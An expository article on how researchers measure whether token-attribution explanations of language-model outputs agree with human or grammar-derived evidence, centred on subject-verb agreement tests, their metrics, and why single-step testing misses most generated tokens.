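# Testing whether explanations of generated text are plausible, beyond single-token agreement tasks

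## What it means for an explanation of generated text to be plausible

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and automatic summaries, write text one small unit at a time. For each unit, a researcher can compute how much each earlier word contributed to the model's choice. The resulting list of words and scores is a simple explanation of that choice. One way to judge such an explanation is by its plausibility, which is roughly whether the high-scoring words are the ones a person would have pointed to. Researchers have a standard way of measuring this for models that sort texts into categories, but for models that write, they have mostly measured it on one word per sentence, chosen beforehand.

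### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software toolkit for explaining text generators, gives the example of "Explanation", which might consist of the tokens "Expl" and "anation". In each generation step, the model predicts one token from the prompt and all tokens written so far. It computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, and adds it to the input for the next step.

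The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = p(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) starts from this formula. Under it, a text of T tokens is T separate predictions, and each may have its own reasons. When a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has", an explanation of "has" concerns a single factor of the product, the probability of "has" given those five words.

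### Three ways of scoring the input

An attribution method gives each input token a score for its contribution to a prediction. Most methods belong to one of three families.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output (say, the logit of "has") changes with each number in an input token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent that token. This gives many values per token, which a further rule must combine into one score. Yin and Neubig (2022) describe two such rules in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. Gradient × input multiplies each value by the matching number in the embedding and adds the results, so a token that lowers the output can get a negative score. Both take little compute, but a gradient only describes the effect of very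 small changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would move the output, in which case the score misses a token that mattered.

Erasure methods take a token out, run the model again and record the drop. If $q(y_t \mid x)$ is the model's output for token $y_t$ on the full input $x$, the score of input token $x_i$ is

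$$S(x_i) = q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

Erasure measures a real change in the output, but it requires one extra run per input token. It also gives the model text with gaps, which is unlike anything in its training. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, only the word "the" in a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Some of the change in output after an erasure may therefore come from the unfamiliar gap rather than the missing word.

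Attention methods use a model's attention weights as importance scores. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token's internal representation mixes in information from earlier tokens according to these weights. Using them requires no extra computation. However, they show where information flows within a layer, and one can often change them without much effect on the prediction, as Pramanik and colleagues note. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the weights do not depend on which output token one wants to explain, so "has" and "have" would get the same explanation after the same five words.

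The families also give different results from one another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 to explain why the model favoured "has" over "have" after a subject headed by "report". Two gradient scores and an erasure score failed to single out "report", and their results also differed from one another. The paper's own method, which adds up each token's contributions to the logits layer by layer, did single it out. Whether this counts against the other three depends on what one wants from an explanation.

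### Plausible and faithful

A rationale is the set of input tokens marked as the reason for a prediction, either by a method (a model rationale) or by people (a human rationale). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that plausibility and faithfulness, which earlier work had often conflated, should be kept separate. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

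An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious. They also advise researchers not to use human judgement to test faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

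Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still organise the evaluation part of their survey *Towards Transparent AI* around the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness remains harder to assess because researchers can measure it only indirectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these indirect measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

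"Plausible" has come to mean two things. One, used by Jacovi and Goldberg, is "convincing". Measuring plausibility in this sense means measuring readers' reactions, and a fluent paragraph can do well without pointing to any input word. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness and objects to pursuing it on ethical grounds. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, to describe reasons a model may write for a choice without identifying what produced the choice.

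Sarti and colleagues use the other sense, defining plausibility as the alignment between model rationales and the input words that human annotators identify as salient. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg for this definition, although it is narrower than what Jacovi and Goldberg wrote. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, are between the two senses, because they describe alignment with human intuitions but test for it with labels that they derive from grammar.

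From here on, plausibility means how well a model's rationale agrees with the evidence people would point to. This definition leaves out much of what makes an explanation useful to a reader, but it gives a score that anyone can recompute once people have labeled the evidence.

### One sentence, scored in full

Sarti and colleagues illustrate the usual test with a sentence adapted from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar: "A report about the Impressionists has/have won the writing competition." The model gets the first five words, and the prediction to explain is "has". The verb is singular because "report" is singular, so "report" is the cue, meaning the earlier token that a person or a rule marks as the right evidence.

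Suppose that each word is one token and that some attribution method returns the following made-up scores.

| Word | A | report | about | the | Impressionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cue? | no | yes | no | no | no |

The method has put the most weight on the wrong noun and the second most on the right one. The human labels are yes or no, while the scores are graded, so comparing them to judge how bad this error is requires either a cut-off or a ranking.

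A cut-off of 0.25 selects "report" and "Impressionists". Precision is the share of selected words that are cues, which is 1/2. Recall is the share of cues that are selected, which is 1/1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. Intersection-over-union is the number of words that are both selected and cues, divided by the number that are either, which gives 1/2.

Ranking the words by score requires no cut-off. From highest to lowest, the order is "Impressionists", "report", "A", "the", "about". The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first cue, which is 1/2 here because "report" is second. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over many sentences. Yin and Neubig report this average, as do Ferrando and colleagues.

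The area under the precision-recall curve takes in the whole ranking. Lower the cut-off past one word at a time and note precision and recall at each stop. After "Impressionists" both are zero. After "report" recall jumps to 1 with precision at 0.5, and from there precision falls while recall has nowhere left to go. Multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adding up gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. (Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.25 instead, so on inputs this short it pays to check which convention a paper follows.)

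Now move the cut-off and leave the scores alone.

| Cut-off | Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection-over-union | Reciprocal rank | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Impressionists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | + report | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | + A | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | + the | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
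| 0.01 | + about | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 0.67 for the same explanation depending on the cut-off, while the last two columns do not change. This matters in practice. In their main experiments, Sarti and colleagues select every token whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average for that example. Here the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the cut-off is about 0.33. F1 is zero because "Report" falls 0.03 short.

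They therefore suggest reading F1 as a lower bound on plausibility and the area under the curve as an upper bound, as if someone had found the best cut-off. This is only a rule of thumb, since the best cut-off in the table gives an F1 of 0.67, which is above the area of 0.50.

The ranking metrics also have a weakness on short inputs, where even a random ranking can score well. A random ranking of five words gives a single cue an expected reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46. The method's 0.50 is barely better than chance, so any such score should be reported with a random baseline.

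The labels affect the scores as much as the metric does. A second annotator might well mark "A" along with "report", since "A" is also a sign of the singular. The reciprocal rank would stay at 0.50, because it depends only on the highest-ranked cue, while the area would rise to 0.58. F1 at the 0.25 cut-off would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, because the selection would miss one of the two cues.

### One label, or a label for every token

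These difficulties are manageable in classification, where a text has one label and annotators can mark the passages that support it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, the standard benchmark of this kind, from seven datasets that pair labels with human rationales. The labels include whether a film review is positive or negative and whether a clinical trial found that a treatment had an effect. Average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets. For six of the seven, the researchers report agreement between annotators on what to mark, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.62 and 0.85. Annotators agree closely enough for their markings to serve as a reference, although they do not mark exactly the same words.

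ERASER uses the metrics from the worked example but allows inexact matches for longer passages, because an extra word at the edge of a passage rarely changes its meaning. A selected passage counts as a match if its intersection-over-union with a human-marked one is above 0.5, and the benchmark computes an F1 over matches. ERASER also separates rationales that are sufficient for the label from those that are comprehensive, meaning that annotators marked all the evidence. If a negative review contains ten critical phrases and an annotator marked only three, a method that selects the other seven will look implausible even though those phrases are also evidence. ERASER therefore includes comprehensive rationales for part of its data.

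Even in this favourable setting, agreement with people did not show that the model relied on the marked words. On the film reviews, attention scores matched the human rationales better than LIME's scores did (areas of 0.417 and 0.280). LIME is an erasure-type method that fits a simple model to the effects of many deletions. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting the words attention ranked highest. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did better on both measures.

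Explaining a classifier's prediction requires one score per input token, but explaining generated text requires a matrix with a score for every input token at every generation step, as Sarti and colleagues explain in *Inseq*. The input grows at each step because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. A 100-token prompt with a 200-token answer therefore requires 200 separate explanations, with 39,900 scores in total.

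Nobody has 200 human rationales to compare with these explanations, and for many tokens it is unclear what a human rationale would be. Vafa and colleagues use a news sentence that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality". For GPT-2's prediction of "constitutionality", their method selects "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and most readers would probably have marked similar words. It is much harder to say which words readers should mark for the word "the" just before "constitutionality".

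## How the single-token agreement test works

In English, a present-tense verb must agree with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A parser can find the subject automatically, so researchers can identify the earlier word that justifies the verb's form without manual annotation. The usual one-step test, which scores the explanation of a single token chosen in advance, uses this rule to determine its reference evidence.

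### Labels from grammar

The data were originally used to test whether a network had learned grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences just before a present-tense verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and trained a small network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It got 0.83% of the verbs wrong, but most sentences were easy because the subject often stands right next to the verb. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does here, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors it reached 17.6%. Tests of explanations also need attractors,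 because without them an explanation that always highlights the nearest noun would look right.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, turned these sentences into a test of attribution methods. They objected that labels from human annotators are expensive and reflect what people attend to, while a good explanation should reflect what the network uses. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, the surname "Kolstad" appeared 13 times, 11 of them in an electronics group. A network that sorted posts by topic had probably learned the name as a sign of electronics, and an attribution method highlighted it, but the human annotator did not. Labels from grammar avoid the expense but only partly solve the second problem, since using them means assuming that a network that gets the verb right did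 so by using the subject.

The test had two criteria. If the network predicted the correct number, the highest-scoring word should be the subject. Whether or not the prediction was correct, the highest-scoring word should be a noun with the number that the network predicted. For example, suppose the network predicts a singular verb after "the link provided by the editor above". An explanation that scores "link" highest meets both criteria, while one that scores "editor" highest meets only the second.

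One of the best methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs according to their contributions. It ranked the subject highest in 86% to 91% of correct predictions, depending on the type of network. A randomly chosen word was the subject in 27% of cases, and the word directly before the verb was the subject in about 66%. LIMSSE, a method that Poerner and colleagues designed, was the best at explaining topic classification but reached at most 67% here. It learns from random snippets of up to six words, so it cannot detect a link between a verb and a subject further away. When the networks predicted the wrong grammatical number, relevance propagation ranked a noun of the predicted number highest in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with about 12% for a random word.

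The test's grammatical labels miss some words that could count as evidence. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good reason to expect a plural verb, but an explanation that highlights it gets no credit because "few" is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores somewhat unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods still hold. This is true as long as the missing labels do not lower one method's scores more than another's.

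### Cues, attractors and two pass rules

The networks in that study could only answer "singular" or "plural". Ding and Koehn adapted the test to language models in 2021. They took texts that stop just before a verb and sorted the nouns in each into two sets. The cue set $C$ contains every noun with the same grammatical number as the correct verb, and the attractor set $A$ contains every noun with the other number. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", where the next word should be "are", the cue set contains "companies" and the attractor set contains "U.S." and "Europe".

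An attribution method then gives each word $w$ a score $\psi(w)$ for the prediction that the model actually made. If the model predicted the correct form, the explanation passes when

$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in A} \psi(w)$$

If the model predicted the wrong form, the explanation passes when

$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) < \max_{w \in A} \psi(w)$$

In the example about the Impressionists, "report" scored 0.30 and "Impressionists" scored 0.40. Both rules require the highest-scoring noun to match the verb form the model predicted, so these scores pass as an explanation of "have" but fail as an explanation of "has".

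The reversed rule matters because an explanation should account for what the model did, not what it should have done. If a model writes "A report about the Impressionists have", the word "Impressionists" probably led it to the plural. An explanation that highlights "report" would pick out the grammatical subject but misdescribe the model. A test with a fixed set of correct labels would still mark that explanation as correct.

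Using both rules also exposes methods whose results don't depend on the prediction. Ding and Koehn tried the gradient norm, which doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. On one dataset of sentences with strong attractors, this version of SmoothGrad passed 95.9% of the time when an LSTM was wrong but only 27.1% of the time when it was right, because it ranked the attractor highest in most cases, whatever the model had predicted. With gradient × input, the pass rate was about 95% under both rules.

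The rules assume that some noun in the text is responsible for the prediction. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found evidence that an LSTM stored singular and masculine as defaults in its weights, and used number and gender information from the words mainly for plural and feminine forms. A singular prediction may therefore not depend on any noun, and neither rule can record this.

The cue set is also loose, because it includes nouns that are not the subject. In one case, a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three attribution methods ranked "recovery" highest, rather than the subject, "fact". This passes the test but would fail the subject criterion of Poerner and colleagues. Ding and Koehn took this as a hint that models may get agreement right by using words other than the subject,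 in which case the looser rule is fairer.

### The probe

A language model predicts a whole word, not just its grammatical number. Ding and Koehn give the example "At the polling station people", which a model might continue with "vote". "People" explains why the verb is plural, and "polling station" explains why it is "vote" rather than "sing". A method that gives "station" the highest score may describe the model correctly but would still fail the test, because "station" is singular, which makes it an attractor.

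Their solution was to change what the model predicts. The last layer of a language model computes the logits from $h$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Ding and Koehn replaced this layer with a probe, a new layer that scores only two tags, such as SINGULAR and PLURAL. They trained the probe on text in which they had tagged the verbs, and left the rest of the model as it was. The logit of "vote" in the original model is $u_{\text{vote}} \cdot h$, where $u_{\text{vote}}$ is a list of weights for that word. The probe's score for the plural is $v_{\text{PLURAL}} \cdot h$, and its gradient with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of an input word is

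$$\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} v_{\text{PLURAL}}$$

An input word now gets a large gradient only if changing it moves $h$ in the direction the probe reads. The influence of "polling station" on the choice between "vote" and "sing" should mostly move $h$ in other directions, so it adds little to the gradient.

The test therefore covers only one property of the next word and does not explain why the model chose "vote" from its whole vocabulary. It also measures that property through a layer that the model does not have when it generates text. A probe might find the plural in $h$ even if the original last layer made little use of it.

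### Four datasets and three networks

Ding and Koehn built four test sets, two for the number of a verb and two for the gender of a pronoun.

| Dataset | Agreement | Text | Cases | Example and tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | number | natural sentences | 1,448 | "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", PLURAL |
| Syneval | number | templates | 6,280 | "the consultant that loves the parents", SINGULAR |
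| CoNLL-2012 | gender | natural documents | 586 | a news report about Ehud Barak, MASCULINE |
| Winobias | gender | templates | 1,000 | "The bride examined the son for injuries because", FEMININE |

People labeled the grammar of the Penn Treebank's 49,168 sentences. From these, Ding and Koehn kept only cases with at least one attractor and left out those where the verb directly follows its subject. Syneval, from Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), contains about 350,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" and the same sentence with "smile". Ding and Koehn used the sections with the strongest attractors.

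The CoNLL-2012 cases usually have several hundred words of context, and the last person mentioned before the pronoun is always of the opposite gender to the pronoun. The researchers had no usable gender labels for this corpus, so they inferred gender from pronouns, titles and names. In WinoBias either pronoun makes sense, so they treated the feminine one as correct. This choice doesn't affect the overall pass rate, because the top noun only has to match whatever the model predicted.

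They tested an LSTM, a QRNN (a relative of the LSTM that processes several neighbouring words at once) and a 16-layer transformer. All three attribution methods used gradient × input. The first used the plain gradient, SmoothGrad averaged the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients added up gradients at 100 points on the path from a baseline input to the real one. The table gives the share of explanations that passed.

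| Network | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL-2012 | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
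| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

(The 0.669 for the plain gradient on the QRNN must contain an error, because the published rates for correct and wrong predictions are 0.638 and 0.546, and an average cannot exceed both.)

A random choice between cues and attractors passes about half the time on every dataset. The plain gradient on the LSTM passed less often than that on all four datasets. On Syneval, replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad raised the pass rate from 0.304 to 0.950 with the same model and predictions, so a low pass rate may come from the attribution method rather than the model.

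A more informative baseline always chooses the nearest noun. On Syneval, it passes 14% of cases when the model is right and 86% when the model is wrong, because the nearest noun is usually the attractor. SmoothGrad on the transformer passed 87.9% and 92.0% respectively, so most of the evidence in its favour comes from the correct predictions, where the baseline usually fails. On CoNLL-2012, the baseline passes 0% of correct predictions and 100% of wrong ones.

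The Penn Treebank provides less evidence about the reversed rule because the transformer was wrong on only 8.1% of its cases, or about 117. SmoothGrad passed 73.7% of those.

The transformer's lead was largest on the long CoNLL-2012 documents, although the three networks predicted the pronouns about equally well. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients shrink as they pass back word by word through an LSTM or QRNN, while attention gives a transformer a direct path to distant words. If so, the LSTM and QRNN scored lower because gradients explain them badly over long distances, not because they used worse evidence.

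### Do the explanations stay the same?

A high pass rate does not show that an explanation is faithful, so Ding and Koehn also checked whether explanations stayed stable under changes they assumed would not affect the model's reasoning. To test input consistency, they swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because". To test model consistency, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' explanations on the same text. In each case they measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together and around 0 if they are unrelated.

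SmoothGrad on the transformer had an input consistency of 0.60 to 0.78 and a model consistency of 0.57 to 0.69. On the LSTM, it passed the plausibility test in 98.4% of Winobias cases, but its model consistency was only 0.07 for feminine predictions and 0.14 for masculine ones. Both results are possible because each Winobias text has one cue and one attractor, and the pass rules compare only those two nouns. Model consistency is a correlation over every word, so the two nouns can keep their order while the scores of the other words change almost completely.

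Low model consistency is hard to interpret, though. A smaller model may produce the same outputs in a different way, in which case a faithful method should give different explanations. Pass rates also depended on model size. When a three-layer QRNN replaced the original four-layer one, the pass rate of Integrated Gradients on Syneval rose from 0.797 to 0.981. Ding and Koehn therefore advise researchers to run these tests on the exact model they want to explain.

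### A later version without the probe

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues ran a one-step test without altering the model. They explained the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect word, and ranked every earlier token instead of comparing only nouns. They did not use a reversed rule, so they always treated the word that supports the correct form as the evidence, even when the model preferred the incorrect form.

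The main method, ALTI-Logit, accounts for how a transformer mixes information from different tokens across layers. Suppose that, at one layer, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the input token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution at that layer is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. ALTI-Logit adds up these contributions over all layers. A simpler version, called Logit, ignores the mixing and assigns each position's full contribution to the input token at that position.

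The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the evidence for the small version of GPT-2. Two columns use the agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues. The last uses a task where the model must complete a sentence like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with "Evelyn", and the evidence is the earlier mention of that name.

| Method | Agreement, evidence 8 tokens back on average | Agreement, 16.4 tokens back | Names, 14.9 tokens back |
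|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.641 | 0.566 | 1.000 |
| Logit | 0.558 | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| Gradient norm | 0.432 | 0.433 | 0.860 |
| Erasure | 0.389 | 0.371 | 0.865 |
| Gradient × input | 0.298 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.245 |

ALTI-Logit did best on agreement, and its advantage over the simpler version grew when the evidence was further away. It scored 0.638, 0.625 and 1.000 on the much larger GPT-2 XL, although the results on BLiMP sentences were less uniform. Gradient × input did worse than random in all three columns, which fits the plain gradient's poor results in 2021.

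Ferrando and colleagues again ran into the problem of unlabeled evidence. They dropped two sets of sentences because many began with phrases like "Many people", where "many" shows the plural as clearly as the noun does. They also found that the labeled evidence contributed less when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong word. This is partly arithmetic, since the contributions are parts of the same logit difference that determines which word the model prefers. The finding also doesn't identify the word that misled the model, which is the purpose of the reversed rule.

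### The test on newer models

Tests of this kind remained in use. *NormXLogit* (2024) compared attribution scores with evidence marked by a parser. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) also used pairs of correct and incorrect words, but judged explanations by replacing tokens and measuring the effect. In 2025, Palikhe and colleagues included the two pass rules and the two consistency tests among the established ways to evaluate explanations.

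On Syneval, the 2021 transformer predicted the right tag in only 59.4% of cases, so the reversed rule applied often. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) found that the largest open models they tested preferred the correct sentence in 96.0% to 99.5% of English agreement pairs. Their sentences mix easy and hard cases, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the reversed rule now applies to few cases in ordinary text.

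Models still make wrong predictions on harder sentences. In the same study, attractors made models less certain of the correct form. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes how models still have trouble with agreement in complex structures, and *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) notes that errors generally increase with the number of attractors, in people as well as in models. To apply the reversed rule today, one has to collect such sentences deliberately.

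## Why testing stayed at one step, and what that misses

A model makes a prediction for every token it writes, but the agreement test scores only one prediction per sentence. Sarti and colleagues (2023) criticised this practice. They described several problems that arise with generated text but not with classification, and observed that earlier studies had avoided them by testing a single, well-chosen step. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, listed 17 difficulties in building datasets, designing explanations and evaluating them. Some of these already affect a test of one token and get worse as the test covers more tokens.

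### Labels are free only where grammar fixes the answer

A parser can label "pictures" as the cue for "are" in "The pictures of the cat are", but few other word choices follow a grammar rule like this. If the sentence continues with "hanging in the hall", a reader might say that "pictures" explains "hanging", but no rule requires that word, and evidence for "hall" is hard to name.

Without a rule, researchers must rely on their own expectations, which are easier to dispute. For *SyntaxShap* (2024), Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady collected 22 cases where Mistral 7B, an open language model, continued a sentence as if a negation were not there, as in "A father is not a father". They expected the negation to get a low score, since the prediction did not reflect it. Their attribution method measures how much the predicted probability changes when a word joins various groups of other words.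 It ranked the negation first in more than 80% of cases. They concluded that the model reasons differently from people. But the expectation may have been wrong, because a word can strongly affect a prediction without making it sensible.

### Many words for one slot, several reasons for one word

Sarti and colleagues point out that words with the same meaning, such as "PC" and "computer", compete for the same place in a sentence. This can distort an explanation. Suppose a model continuing "He cleaned his old PC and sold the" gives the next word these made-up probabilities.

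| Next word | Full input | Without the earlier "PC" |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| computer | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Either word | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the model picks "computer", the erasure score of the earlier "PC" is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the earlier word seems to count against the choice. Yet a person would give that word as the reason for the choice, and it does raise the combined probability of "computer" and "PC" by 0.3. The score is negative only because "PC" raises the probability of its own repetition even more. The agreement test largely avoids this problem because it compares only two forms of one verb.

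Random sampling makes the problem worse. Given "Studio executive is an employee of a film", GPT-2 produced "studio" with one random seed, but "company" or "firm" would also have been reasonable. A reader might attribute "studio" to the first word of the prompt and "company" to "employee". Amara and colleagues note that a different seed can therefore change the whole explanation. In a longer text, a different word also changes the input to every later step, so labels made for one output may not fit another.

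Even a single word usually has several reasons behind it, as in Ding and Koehn's example of "vote" after "At the polling station people". An annotator thinking of the meaning would mark only "polling station", so an explanation that highlighted "people" would look implausible. "Has" and "have" differ only in number, so there is only one reason to look for when asking why a model chose one over the other. For other words, the tester has to name an alternative to narrow the question.

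### Most tokens have no obvious cue

Amara and colleagues call a token explainable if some earlier words strongly influence its prediction. They note that people often do not consider function words such as articles explainable, and they let people choose which tokens deserve an explanation. In the sentence about the Impressionists, this would probably rule out "about" and both uses of "the". For such a token, any set of highlighted words is as good as another, and including its score in an average mostly adds noise.

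Tokens that are only pieces of words are another difficulty. In one example from the paper, the tokenizer splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". A model that has written "Himal" will almost certainly write "ayas" next, mainly because of "Himal". Pointing to "Himal" may be a good explanation, but no annotator would think of marking it. An evaluation that covers every step would include many such predictions, which an agreement test can leave out.

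Even when a cue exists, researchers often know only part of the answer. Amara and colleagues compare "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" with a version in which "strict" replaces "loving". If the swap alters the continuation, the adjective is clearly decisive. But the comparison doesn't show what score "grandmother" or "however" should get, and "however" surely matters too. The number of decisive words also varies from token to token, so a cut-off that works for a verb with one subject may be too strict for a word that depends on a whole clause.

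### The model writes a different text

Annotators normally mark evidence in a reference text written by a person, but a model generating its own text may write something different. Sarti and colleagues checked how often translation models produced the French words that annotators had marked as depending on earlier sentences. Their best model did so in 83% and 68% of cases on two sets of pronoun examples, but in only 38% of cases on examples about word choice. In the other 62%, the model's translation did not contain the marked word, so the annotators' label did not apply to any word in it.

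One way around this is to make the model process the reference text and explain its predictions there. All the labels then fit, but the explanations concern a text that the model might never have written. Sarti and colleagues instead matched the labels to the model's own translations, which loses any labels that have no match. The problem doesn't arise in an agreement test, because the words before the verb are a prompt and the tester scores the two verb forms whether or not the model would have produced either.

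### Explaining every token used to be expensive

Most attribution methods explain one token at a time. Integrated Gradients with 100 points needs 100 gradient computations to explain a one-token verb, but 20,000 to explain a 200-token answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, report that this method can take more than ten hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens. That is about seven seconds per token, which is practical for a one-step test.

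Newer methods are much faster. Pan and colleagues explain a whole stretch of output at once and report speedups of more than 130 times. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explained 16 full responses from an 8-billion-parameter model in about 11 seconds in total. Both save time by producing one set of scores for the whole stretch rather than one for each token. Scoring each token can also be fast. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), whose method is designed for models that process images and text, computes a matrix of influences once and reuses it. Explaining all generated tokens instead of one stretch raised its typical running time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

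Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to stop at one step, but annotators' time still is. At one minute per token, a person would need more than three hours to mark the evidence for one 200-token answer, and studies usually need several annotators to measure agreement.

### What a one-step score leaves out

In "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition", the agreement test examines one word out of ten. It ignores, for example, the use of "report" to predict "writing", which Sarti and colleagues mention. That link makes sense because a competition that a report can win is likely to be a writing competition, but it is not a grammatical link. A model could get every verb right for the right reason but choose its content words for bad reasons without changing its score.

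The test's designer chooses which token to examine, so the test covers only phenomena the designer already expected. Sarti and colleagues found a translation error that few people would have thought to test for. A model was translating an English report that South Africa had beaten Zambia "26-00". With the preceding sentences as context, it wrote the score as "26:00", apparently because those sentences gave a starting time of "10:00". Without them, it wrote "26". A test of verbs or pronouns would not have examined this token. The researchers found the error because their method first finds the generated tokens that depend on context, then identifies which earlier words influenced them.

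Writing more tests is only a partial solution. Amara and colleagues point out that there are too many possible changes in wording, grammar and meaning to test them all, and that it is unclear whether any benchmark could cover every property that matters. Annotated data has the same limitation. Sarti and colleagues examined tokens that their method seemed to have flagged by mistake and found that several did depend on context, but the annotators had not marked them because they were looking for something else.

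The test can also penalise a sensible model. Sarti and colleagues give the example of a model that relies mainly on the article "A" to predict "has". "A" always introduces a singular noun, and it may have appeared with "has" more often than "report" did in the training data. If an explanation correctly ranks "A" first and "report" second, its reciprocal rank is only 0.5, because the label includes only the subject. Under Ding and Koehn's scoring rule, which compares only nouns, the explanation would pass, but the test could not detect that the model was using the article.

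One could add "A" to the list of cues, along with "few" and "many". Each addition fixes a case someone has already noticed, but it also makes the test easier to pass because more words count as correct.

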